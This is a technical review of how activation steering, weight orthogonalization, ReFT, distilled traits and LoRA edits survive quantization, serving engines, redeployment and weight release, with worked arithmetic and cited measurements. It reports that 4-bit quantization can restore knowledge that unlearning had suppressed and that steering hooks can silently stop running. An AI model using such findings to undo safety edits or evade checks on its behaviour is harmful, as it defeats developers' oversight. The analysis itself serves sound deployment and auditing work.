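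A distilled change is an ordinary change to the weights, so it has no special protection from further fine-tuning. It might outlast an embedded edit if distillation has spread the behaviour over several pathways, or fade sooner if it depends on small adjustments that new training easily disturbs. Glass and colleagues didn't compare their edited models with models that had learned the same behaviour through training, so their results don't show which is more likely.

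Like the hook, ReFT's function stays intact in a separate file while the model underneath it changes. It may be more sensitive to such changes than a constant vector, because LoReFT calculates its target from the activation. In the earlier LoReFT example, the function added 3 units along R to the activation (2, 1). If the same prompt gives (4, 1) after fine-tuning, the component along R is 3.2 and the target is 7, so the function adds 3.8 units, while a constant vector would still add 3. The larger amount might happen to suit the new model, but the function was trained on the old one. Updating the function takes another training run, while recomputing a difference of means takes only forward passes.

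## What survives quantization

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Engineers often do it after all the training and editing. Weight-only quantization doesn't change the steering vector that a hook adds, but the hook acts on activations that come from slightly different weights. Embedded edits and distilled traits are part of the weights, so the quantizer rounds them too.

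### Rounding to a grid

A quantizer replaces each weight with the nearest value on a grid. If the grid has a step of 0.1, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. The table shows what rounding does to three edits.

| Weight before the edit | Weight after the edit | Rounded values | Change that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.1 |
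| 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.2 and 0.3 | +0.1 |

When weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a change from 0.23 to 0.21 disappears, a change from 0.23 to 0.13 stays the same size, and a change from 0.24 to 0.26 becomes five times as large.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple scheme in which the rounding step for a block of weights is the largest absolute weight divided by 2^(N−1), where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits, so 8-bit rounding preserves much smaller edits.

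Even at 4 bits, small edits to many weights can survive on average. Suppose the grid points are 0.1 apart, the weights are spread evenly between them, and an edit adds 0.02 to every weight in a matrix. A weight that rounded to 0.2 before the edit now rounds to 0.3 only if it started between 0.23 and 0.25, which is one fifth of the interval. So one weight in five moves by 0.1 and the rest don't move, which makes the average change 0.02.

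For a single weight, the rounded change is 0.02 on average with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the noise is twice the size of the edit. But if 10,000 such weights feed into one sum, each with an input of 1, their changes add up to about 200 with a standard deviation of 4. Rounding therefore preserves an edit best when many small changes move the output in the same direction.

This argument fails when the weights are already on the quantization grid. Adding 0.02 to a weight of exactly 0.2 gives 0.22, which rounds back to 0.2. Rounding removes every change smaller than half a step, so an edit made up only of such changes is lost entirely. The argument is also only approximate if the edit changes the largest weight in a block, since that changes the step size for all the others.

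### What rounding leaves along an orthogonalized direction

Rounding partly undoes weight orthogonalization, but it doesn't affect a hook that removes the same direction. The equivalence that Arditi and colleagues proved holds for exact weights, where the edited matrix W′ satisfies rᵀW′ = 0. Quantization adds a matrix of rounding errors, E, and the rounded matrix then writes

rᵀ(W′ + E)t = rᵀEt

along r for an input t. This is usually not zero. A hook that runs on the quantized model subtracts whatever component along r it finds, including one that comes from rounding errors, so it still leaves zero (apart from the rounding of 16-bit arithmetic).

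In the earlier example with r = (0.6, 0.8), the edited matrix was [0.64, −0.48; −0.48, 0.36]. Rounding to a grid with step 0.1 makes it [0.6, −0.5; −0.5, 0.4]. The input (2, 1) now gives (0.7, −0.6), whose component along r is −0.06. This is small compared with the component of 2 that the original matrix produced, but the hook would reduce it to zero.

For a realistic matrix, rounding to 4 bits leaves a component along r roughly 11% as large as the one orthogonalization removed, and rounding to 8 bits leaves about 0.7%. This estimate assumes that the weights have a standard deviation of 1, the largest weight in each block is about 3, the rounding errors are independent, and the original matrix wrote no more along r than along other directions. The 4-bit step is then 0.375. Rounding errors spread evenly over a step have a standard deviation of 0.29 steps, or about 0.11, and so does their combination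 along any unit direction. The component that orthogonalization removed had a standard deviation of about 1, so the leftover is about 11% of it.

The leftover component along r is noise rather than a faint copy of the old signal, because the matrix now writes along r in response to more or less random inputs. The leftover may therefore have little effect on the behaviour. This is a prediction, because no published study appears to have tested an orthogonalized model before and after quantization.

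A constant steering vector stored in a bias should survive quantization better, because weight-only quantizers usually leave biases at 16 bits and don't round them.

### Steering models at 8 and 4 bits

*Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) provides direct evidence on steering with hooks. Bhandari and Wade steered four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each with its weights at three precisions: the original 16 bits, INT8 (8 bits) and NF4, a 4-bit format with grid points placed to suit bell-shaped weight distributions. They kept activations at 16 bits throughout. They added a difference-of-means vector at the last token in one middle layer to make the output's sentiment more positive or negative, or to change the length of the model's reasoning.

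Steering vectors recomputed at INT8 from the same contrasting prompts had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit vectors, and those recomputed at NF4 had similarities of 0.945 to 0.990. The lowest figures came from Llama-3.1-8B. Even at 0.945, the 16-bit vector would move activations almost as far in the NF4 vector's direction as the NF4 vector itself would.

Bhandari and Wade compared how much steering lowered accuracy on grade-school maths in the original and quantized models, using strengths with a matched effect on sentiment. The table shows the drop in the quantized model minus the drop in the original, in percentage points, with 90% confidence intervals. A negative number means that steering lowered accuracy less after quantization.

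| Model | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to 1.6) | 1.4 (−1.6 to 4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 (−3.9 to 6.3) | 1.2 (−5.5 to 7.9) |
| Mistral-7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to 2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| All three | −1.0 (−2.6 to 0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to 3.3) |

They decided in advance to count a difference as negligible if the whole interval lay within 3 points of zero. The combined INT8 result meets that criterion, and the NF4 result is inconclusive. Mistral's apparent advantage under NF4 is misleading because quantization alone cut its accuracy from 54.4% to 35.1%, which left less accuracy for steering to reduce. For that model, the choice of compression mattered much more than the steering.

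After quantization, the strength needed for the same effect on sentiment was between 0.74 and 1.12 times the 16-bit strength, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. This range is wide enough that a developer should retune the strength, even if the vector barely changes.

Reasoning length was harder to control at every precision. Positive steering strengths gradually lengthened the reasoning until the model began running to the token limit. Negative strengths shortened it by 12 to 30% at best, and slightly stronger negative steering made the model stop immediately with an empty answer. Quantization left this pattern largely unchanged. The usable range of strengths differed about 50-fold between models, from ±4 for Mistral to ±200 for Gemma-2-9B.

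These results are provisional because the preregistered test combines 12 cases (three behaviours in each of four models), and only three are complete, all for sentiment. Data collection for sycophancy and truthfulness continues, so Bhandari and Wade present the INT8 result as descriptive and not as the planned confirmation. They also did not test whether a vector from the 16-bit model works on the quantized one, because each model used its own vector.

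### Transferring a hook from the 16-bit model

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, ran that test on the smaller models Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, with hooks that reduce toxic language. One hook added the usual difference of means. Another, the selective map, grouped the activations from toxic and non-toxic comments into 32 clusters each. It paired the toxic clusters with the non-toxic ones using optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions with the least total movement. It then moved each token's activation mainly along the displacements of the nearest toxic clusters.

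Each model continued 3,000 fairly toxic prompts. At the highest strength Makarov tried, the selective map cut toxicity by 88 to 92% under both INT8 and NF4, compared with the unsteered model at the same precision. It also left less toxicity than the difference of means did, as it had at 16 bits.

For NF4, Makarov compared steering the quantized model with hooks fitted to the 16-bit model and with hooks refitted to the quantized one. Transferring the selective map or the difference of means never left significantly more toxicity than refitting it. The confidence intervals rule out an increase of more than 14% of the toxicity that difference-of-means steering leaves. That remaining toxicity was 0.025 to 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1 at the highest strength, so any loss from transfer was small.

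Refitting the difference-of-means vectors on the NF4 model changed them by 11 to 13% of their length. The hook apparently tolerates an error of that size, at least for toxicity in models of about 2 billion parameters. The evidence is weaker because Makarov chose the selective map's settings partly from pilot runs on the same prompts.

Quantization to NF4 also raised average toxicity without steering, by 12% in Granite and 8% in Gemma, although the increase in Gemma was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A developer who measures only how much toxicity the hook removes would miss this increase.

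### A distilled preference can grow or shrink

The closest evidence on distilled steering comes from models that picked up a trait from number sequences, a process that Blank and colleagues explained as learning a steering vector. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 number sequences generated by another copy that was told to love pandas. They merged each LoRA into the weights, then quantized the result with NF4 or Half-Quadratic Quantization (HQQ), which chooses its grid differently. They did the same with control models trained on ordinary number sequences.

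The table shows the average probability that a model names the panda as its favourite animal. The "openly trained" copies learned the preference from text that mentions pandas, and the researchers stopped their training when the preference was about equally strong.

| Precision | Controls | Trained on numbers | Openly trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 17.3% | 53.1% and 55.8% | 50.8% and 51.2% |
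| HQQ, 8 bits | 17.1% | 56.5% and 56.9% | 51.6% and 52.1% |
| HQQ, 4 bits | 16.9% | 60.9% and 66.9% | 50.0% and 51.6% |
| NF4, 4 bits | 18.1% | 27.9% and 29.5% | 53.0% and 51.3% |

At 4 bits, HQQ strengthened the preference learned from numbers and NF4 removed about 70% of it, measured against the controls. Yet the two quantizers made rounding errors of almost the same total size. To test whether the arrangement of the errors mattered, Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors within each group of 64 weights and added them back. Four shuffles gave preferences between 0.22 and 1.58 times the 16-bit strength, a range that could not be predicted from the size of the errors alone.

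The weight change itself survived. Let d be the difference between the trained and the original weights, and d_Q the same difference after quantizing both models. The share of d that remains along its own direction is

⟨d_Q, d⟩ / ⟨d, d⟩,

which was 99.8% for HQQ and 99.4% for NF4. This is what the averaging argument predicts. But the measure ignores everything that rounding adds at right angles to d, and that noise can affect the behaviour too. Inside the model, at layer 14, the activation direction that training had installed also kept more than 93% of its strength under 4-bit HQQ. Masud and Shefa didn't make this measurement under NF4, where the behaviour faded most.

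Rounding noise can weaken the preference even when it affects only weights that training didn't change. Rounding only the output layer, which training had left unchanged, to 3 bits lowered the preference to between 41 and 42%.

The openly learned preference hardly changed under either quantizer. Quantization may more easily change traits hidden in unrelated data, but the difference may also arise because the openly trained copies needed only 9 training steps instead of 342 and their weights changed by a different amount. Masud and Shefa say they can't separate these explanations. The study also covers only one model and one harmless preference. Still, it shows that a model can pass a test for a distilled trait at 16 bits, yet the trait can be much stronger or weaker in the 4-bit version that people use.

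### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

The best-known failure under quantization involves unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge while keeping the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested two unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Gradient ascent makes the model less likely to produce the text to be forgotten, and negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as a bad answer. To protect other abilities, they combined each method with either ordinary training on text to be kept or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the kept text.

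The table shows how closely the models could continue passages from the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, which had learned the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent with training on kept text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with a prediction penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with training on kept text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
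| NPO with a prediction penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding restores knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. It didn't add that knowledge to a model that had never seen the novels, whose score fell from 14.3 to 13.6 at 4 bits. GPTQ and AWQ, two quantizers that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, gave nearly the same results as plain rounding on the news articles.

Zhang and colleagues report that unlearned models retain 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. A later reply, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), gives a rise from about 13% to 54% for the news articles. Much of the gap seems to come from the choice of denominator. Quantization alone cut the original model's recall of the articles from 58.4 to 34.2. Dividing the 4-bit scores in Zhang and colleagues' table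 by 58.4 gives an average of 54%, which measures how much of the original knowledge remains in the quantized model. Dividing them by 34.2 gives 92%, which shows how little effect unlearning still has after quantization.

The disagreement about the cause is more substantial. Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning changes each weight too little to cross a rounding boundary, so the quantized unlearned model is almost the same as the quantized original. They say that if the largest weight is 200, only changes above 12.5 affect a 4-bit model. That is true only of a weight in the middle of its interval; one just below a boundary can cross it with a much smaller change, such as from 0.24 to 0.26. *QUAIL* (2026) says more accurately that a change of less than half a step has a significant probability of leaving the rounded weight the same. By the averaging argument, the minority of weights that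 do cross a boundary can make up for those that don't.

The reply instead treats quantization as a disturbance to the weights. Unlearning leaves them at a point where the loss curves sharply, so even a small disturbance can undo the unlearning. That fits Masud and Shefa's finding that a weight change can survive while its effect on behaviour doesn't.

However, quantization also repaired damage that unlearning had done to other knowledge. For gradient ascent with a prediction penalty, the score on news the model was supposed to keep rose from 23.1 to 45.8 at 4 bits, close to the quantized original model's 48.2. Zhang and colleagues' explanation predicts this, whereas a random disturbance would more often lower the score. Measuring how much of the unlearning change survives along its own direction would help decide between these two explanations.

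If the changes are too small, making them larger should help. Zhang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate on only the most relevant parts of the network. For NPO with a prediction penalty, this reduced the 4-bit score on the novels from 70.9 to 16.1, but the score on knowledge the model should keep also fell, from 50.4 to 34.9. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) similarly concentrates the changes in selected layers and reports that more of them reach half a 4-bit step. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses LoRA for the same purpose.

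Some unlearning survives quantization better. With the method in *RepSelect* (2026), rounding an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 4 or 8 bits raised the probability of the unlearned answers by at most 0.1 points. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) tested 150 unlearned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Among those that had kept their general abilities and counted as unlearned, 4-bit rounding changed most scores only slightly. They also point out that quantization can lower a text-overlap score by making the model write worse, which an evaluator could mistake for better forgetting.

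An embedded steering edit also makes small changes. In the rough calculation above, orthogonalization typically changes a weight by 1/64, or about 4% of a 4-bit step. But these changes all act along one direction, so they should add up better than the scattered changes of unlearning. This has to be measured at the precision users will run.

### Merging an adapter before or after quantizing

How much of a LoRA survives depends on when the engineer merges it. Suppose a weight is 0.23 and the LoRA adds 0.03. On a grid with step 0.1, the order changes the result:

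| Order of steps | Calculation | Weight in use |
|---|---|---|
| Merge, then quantize | 0.23 + 0.03 = 0.26, rounded | 0.3 |
| Quantize, then keep the LoRA separate | 0.23 rounded, plus 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Quantize, merge, then quantize again | 0.2 + 0.03 = 0.23, rounded | 0.2 |

Merging a LoRA into the weights before quantizing them preserves its changes on average over many weights, but adds noise. Keeping the LoRA separate from the quantized weights preserves it exactly. Merging it into weights that are already quantized, then rounding to the same grid again, erases any change smaller than half a quantization step.

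*Scale-QLoRA* (2026) demonstrates the deletion on a model released in 4 bits. After a simple merge and a second rounding, accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 74.0% without the LoRA. A more accurate rounding algorithm would remove the LoRA more completely, because the old weights are the closest grid points to the merged ones. The paper's proposed merging method, which leaves the 4-bit codes unchanged, raised accuracy from 74.6% to 89.4%.

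*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) compares several ways to plan for quantization during training. QLoRA trains a LoRA on top of 4-bit weights, so the LoRA can learn to correct for their rounding errors, but it works exactly as trained only if it stays separate from those weights. L4Q merges the LoRA into the weights before each rounding during training, and adjusts the quantization grid at the same time. LoTA-QAF restricts the LoRA so that the merged weights always land on the grid.

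*QA-LoRA* (2023) instead shifts the grid of values that the quantized weights can take. Quantizers usually store each group of weights as whole numbers with a shared step and a shared offset. *QA-LoRA* limits the LoRA to adding the same amount to every weight in a group, so merging it changes only the offset. If a group contains 0.2 and 0.5 and the LoRA adds 0.02 to both, the new offset gives exactly 0.22 and 0.52. This restriction makes the LoRA less flexible.

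Orthogonalizing a model that is already in 4 bits runs into the same problem. A typical weight changes by only 4% of a quantization step, so rounding the edited matrix again would return nearly every weight to its old value, erasing the edit. An engineer can instead leave the 4-bit matrix Q(W) unchanged and store the correction −r(rᵀQ(W)) beside it at 16 bits, as a rank-one LoRA. Adding the correction removes everything the matrix writes along r, including the part due to rounding errors, but this works only in software that loads the correction.

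## What survives redeployment and weight release

Suppose a developer steers an 8-billion-parameter chat model towards brevity and tests it on a research machine. The model is then moved to the software that will serve it to users, later to a new version, and finally to public release. An edit embedded in the weights goes wherever the weight file goes, but a hook is lost unless someone copies its parts and reinstalls them.

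### What has to travel with each form

| Form | What has to travel | What can fail silently |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | Original weights, vector, layer, strength, token positions and code | Without the vector or code, the model runs unsteered. With a wrong setting, the steering is too weak, too strong or in the wrong place. |
| Embedded edit | Edited weights and any changed entries in the model's configuration file | The loading software may ignore a bias that the editor added. |
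| ReFT | Original weights, the function's parameters, layers, token positions and code | The model runs without the function, or the function edits the wrong tokens. |
| Distilled steering, merged | Trained weights | Someone may load the original file by mistake. |
| Distilled steering, separate LoRA | Original weights, the LoRA and its scaling factor | The model runs without the LoRA or with the wrong strength. |

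The strength is easy to lose because some files store a vector at full length and others scale it to length 1. In the brevity example, the developer adds 5d to the activation (2, 1), where d = (0.6, 0.8), and gets (5, 5). If the file contains only d and the new software uses a strength of 1, the activation moves only a fifth as far, to (2.6, 1.8). The model still writes fluent answers, but they are longer than they were in the tests.

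Layer numbers cause similar mistakes. Hugging Face's Transformers library counts the embeddings as hidden state 0, so hidden state 15 is the output of the fifteenth layer, which its code calls layer 14. An error of one layer may do little harm, but a large error could be harmful. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained fixed vectors at different depths to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning. The vectors worked well in the lower and middle layers but worse near the output.

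"The output of a layer" can also mean different things in different software. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, passes the residual stream between Llama layers as two tensors, the latest MLP output and everything before it, and adds them later. A constant vector can be added to either tensor, because the sum is the same. Ablation has to act on the sum, because a hook that edits only the MLP output doesn't remove the component along d in the other tensor.

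### Why hooks conflict with precompiled execution

A GPU runs a model as many small programs called kernels, and launching each one from the CPU takes time. *RoCoKV* (2026) explains that serving engines save this time with CUDA graphs, which record a series of kernel launches once and then replay it. The recorded work can't require the CPU and GPU to wait for each other. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) adds that a replay always uses the same tensor shapes and memory addresses.

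An ordinary PyTorch hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so a replay skips it. If an engineer registers the hook after the recording, it has no effect on replayed passes and raises no error. If the engineer registers it before the recording, the graph captures the kernels the hook launches during the recording, which can work for adding a fixed vector. But if the hook contains an "if" statement, Python evaluates it only once, during the recording, and replays use the same branch for every later user.

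One solution is eager mode, in which the CPU launches each kernel separately. Hooks run normally in this mode, but inference is slower. The other solution is to build the steering into the graph as GPU operations that read the vector, the strength and the list of steered users from fixed memory addresses. Those values can then change before each pass without re-recording the graph.

### How vLLM Hook steers single requests

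IBM's *vLLM Hook* is an open-source plugin that lets developers read and change activations in vLLM. The developer writes a configuration file for a particular model. The steering section of this file sets the method, the strength, the layers and the location of the vector, and a single request can override these settings (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *vLLM Hook v1*). The file therefore contains much of what is needed to redeploy a hook, but the vector is stored in a separate file.

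Version 1 builds the steering into vLLM's CUDA graphs by default. It can also install ordinary PyTorch hooks, which run only in eager mode. Version 0 attached to vLLM differently, by replacing part of the engine with its own modified copy. Code that attaches to the engine needs maintenance as the engine changes. The announcement of *vLLM-Lens*, a similar plugin, mentions a rival tool that worked with only one release of vLLM at the time.

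Steering one request is harder than it sounds because vLLM processes tokens from many users in the same forward pass. The activations form a table with one row per token, and the steering has to change only some rows:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + mᵢcv,

where mᵢ is 1 if row i belongs to a request that asked for steering and 0 otherwise. *vLLM-Lens* works out which rows to steer from the engine's own record of where each request begins. OrigaMI, the system that Blum and colleagues built on vLLM, stores one bit for each pair of request and intervention, and the steering kernel reads these bits on the GPU.

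### When the cache and the hook disagree

While a model generates an answer, the engine stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. A vector added at layer 15 changes the keys and values in every later layer, so the cache holds effects of the steering.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when an older release of vLLM recomputed part of its cache, it did so without the steering that the researchers had applied through PyTorch hooks. The paper mentions this only as a technical caution and doesn't measure the effect. In principle, a long answer could start out steered and then continue from a partly unsteered cache.

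Sharing a cache between users carries a related risk. Engines often reuse the stored keys and values when two prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions. If only the first request was steered, the second could reuse keys and values computed with steering. The engine can prevent this by sharing a cache only between requests with identical steering. Blum and colleagues say OrigaMI doesn't yet support different interventions for requests that share a cached beginning. An embedded edit avoids both problems because every pass uses the same weights.

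### How much computation a hook adds

Consider directional ablation in an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. The hook acts after every attention block and every MLP block, which makes 64 sites. At each site, computing the component rᵀh takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. Multiplying r by this component and subtracting the result from h takes the same number again. The total is

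64 × 4 × 4,096 ≈ 1 million operations per token.

The forward pass does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of the 8 billion weights, or 16 billion operations per token. Ablation adds about 0.007% to that total. Adding an already scaled vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions per token.

Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, makes similar estimates and points out that adding little computation is a weak argument for steering, because prompts add little too. He calculates that a 100-token instruction adds 0.06% to the computation in a 7-billion-parameter model with a 4,096-token context. He also notes that vectors and adapters require extra files and integration work.

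The measured slowdown is much larger than calculated. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, added steering to vLLM and timed a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers. They used vectors of zeros so that steering wouldn't change the length of the answers. The table shows tokens per second for answers of up to 2,048 tokens, and the loss compared to plain vLLM.

| Steering | One request at a time | Many requests together |
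|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 58.6 (−13.6%) | 7,244 (−4.2%) |
| All 28 layers | 56.8 (−16.2%) | 7,074 (−6.5%) |
| Three vectors at all layers | 52.3 (−23.0%) | 6,854 (−9.4%) |

Steering 28 layers takes 28 times as much arithmetic as steering one, but the loss in throughput was only about one and a half times as large when many requests ran together. Most of the slowdown must therefore come from the overhead of running the steering code at all, such as launching extra kernels and moving activations in and out of memory.

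Keeping the steering inside the CUDA graph reduces this slowdown. Blum and colleagues report an average throughput loss of 1.84% with OrigaMI across nine interventions and four models. Steering at every layer caused the largest loss, but on Llama-3.1-8B it was at most 6%. When they ran four of the interventions on EasySteer in eager mode, throughput fell by 56 to 82%. In EasySteer's CUDA graph mode, steering with a simple vector was about as fast as on OrigaMI, but more complex steering reduced throughput by up to 39%. Blum and colleagues were testing their own system, but Xu and colleagues also found a slowdown of a few percent for simple steering when the server is busy.

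IBM's figures are similar. In *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) timed a small Microsoft model at 2.672 seconds without steering and 2.712 seconds with it, an increase of 1.5%. The same steering took 25.122 seconds in Hugging Face's library. That gap is weak evidence about steering itself, because *vLLM-Lens* describes the Hugging Face library as generally around ten times slower than vLLM.

Some hooks are slow by design. The steering module in *SteerVLM* (2025), built for a model that accepts images and text, raised GPU time from 137 to 372 milliseconds. Most of the increase came from an extra forward pass that recorded the unsteered activations for comparison.

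Sun and colleagues cite steering's change to the forward pass as a reason to prefer weight edits, but they concede that engineering can reduce the problem. Engineering has now largely done so for simple steering. The remaining work is mostly writing the steering code for a particular engine, keeping it compatible with new releases and checking that it runs.

### Moving to a new model version

A new version of a model has a new weight file. If the developer trains it from the edited model, it inherits the edit, though the behaviour may fade during training. Otherwise, someone has to make the edit again.

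Steering vectors and LoRAs are stored separately from the model, so a developer can try to load old ones into a new model. If the activation sizes differ, such as 5,120 numbers instead of 4,096, the software stops with an error. If the sizes match, the software runs even when the vector no longer represents what it did in the old model.

The risk is greatest when the developer trained the new version from scratch. A model's behaviour doesn't depend on how its residual stream is rotated, so two models can behave alike but use different directions. Suppose the old model's brevity direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the new model's is (−0.8, 0.6), which is 90 degrees away. Adding five units of the old vector to the new model then changes brevity by 5 × (0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.

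*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) studied small models that differed only in their random starting points. In Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, steering vectors from one training run had the opposite effect in another. The paper extrapolates this result to any pair of large models trained independently, which is a big leap. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, so a vector from one model might more often have no effect in another than the opposite effect.

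A developer can translate a steering vector to a new model by running the old and new models on the same texts and fitting a rotation between their activations. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) learns a similar map from a small model to a larger one in the same family. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) reconstructs a direction in an unfamiliar model from its activations on a shared set of texts, without any examples of the behaviour. But all three approaches require running the new model, and a developer who still has the original contrasting prompts can run those instead to compute a new vector directly. The prompts and behavioural tests are therefore more useful than the old vector when moving to a new model.

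### Control, rollback and auditing on a server

| | Hook | Separate LoRA | Merged edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different behaviour for different users | Choose the vector and strength for each request | Choose the LoRA for each request | Run a separate model for each variant |
| Storage per variant of an 8B model at 16 bits | 8 KB for one vector | About 2 MB for rank-one ablation | 16 GB |
| Rollback | Turn the hook off | Stop selecting the LoRA | Load the earlier weights |
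| Record of what ran | Vector, layer, positions and strength for each request | The LoRA used for each request | The identity of the weight file |

Separate LoRAs are more practical to serve because, as Ko and Chen note, vLLM supports them without a plugin but has no built-in way to change activations. Developers can also use them to apply weight orthogonalization for only some users, with a rank-one LoRA for each edited matrix. For Llama-3.1-8B, these LoRAs contain about a million parameters in total. The serving software must accept a LoRA on the embedding matrix as well as on the attention and MLP matrices.

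Rollback is fastest with a hook. OrigaMI can turn off an intervention between two forward passes in microseconds. Blum and colleagues compared this with restarting vLLM, which took 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model. During a restart, the server can't respond to requests, and requests in progress lose their caches. A provider with a spare server could roll back a merged edit without interrupting service by starting the earlier model there before redirecting users.

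Turning off a hook partway through an answer doesn't fully undo the steering. The cache still holds keys and values from steered tokens, and later tokens attend to them. A complete rollback must also clear the cache.

Merged edits are easier to audit than runtime hooks. A checksum, which is a short code computed from a file's contents, shows whether two servers have the same edited weights. An auditor who has the original file can subtract the original weights from the edited ones to see exactly what changed. A hooked model's weights have the same checksum whether the hook is on or off, so the operator has to keep a log of the steering settings. Even an accurate log records only the settings the operator requested, so it would look normal if a graph replay skipped the hook.

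A better check measures the activations. After ablation, the component along r should be zero, apart from rounding error. Saving complete activations for four layers of an 8,000-token sequence takes 268 MB, according to vLLM, while saving only the component along r would take about 65 KB. To check a constant vector, the operator can regularly send fixed test prompts and compare the answers with those from a server known to be steering correctly.

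### Who controls the change after release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, each recipient decides how to run them. The developer can include a steering vector, a configuration file and hook code, but someone who loads the weights in standard software gets the unsteered model. This can happen unintentionally, if the recipient overlooks the extra files or chooses an engine that can't use them. ReFT has the same weakness because it also needs a hook.

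An edit embedded in the weights, or steering distilled into merged weights, reaches everyone who loads the file or a copy of it. It sets the model's default behaviour but can't enforce it, since anyone able to retrain the model or restore its original weights can undo the change. An added bias may be lost on loading, because some software only prints a warning when it finds an unexpected entry, then runs the model without it.

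Developers also can't roll back a weight change after publishing the model. If the change turns out to make answers less truthful, they can publish a corrected file but can't replace the copies people already have. They can't retest the model after each recipient fine-tunes or quantizes it, either.

A provider that keeps the weights and offers fine-tuning as a service has much more control than one that releases them. Customers supply training data and receive answers, but never receive the model file or choose the code that runs it. The provider can train the customer's version with the steering hook off, compute a new steering vector from the finished model and test the behaviour before giving the customer access. If the test fails, the provider can adjust the strength, look for another direction or withhold the model.

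The provider could do the same with an embedded edit, since it still has the unedited weights. The protection comes from controlling the weights and the serving software, while a hook mainly makes corrections faster. Both methods still require a lot of testing. If 1,000 customers each have their own LoRA on a shared model, the provider can add the same vector for all of them, but each LoRA changes the activations differently. Testing each customer's model with 300 prompts would require 300,000 answers every time the provider changed the vector.
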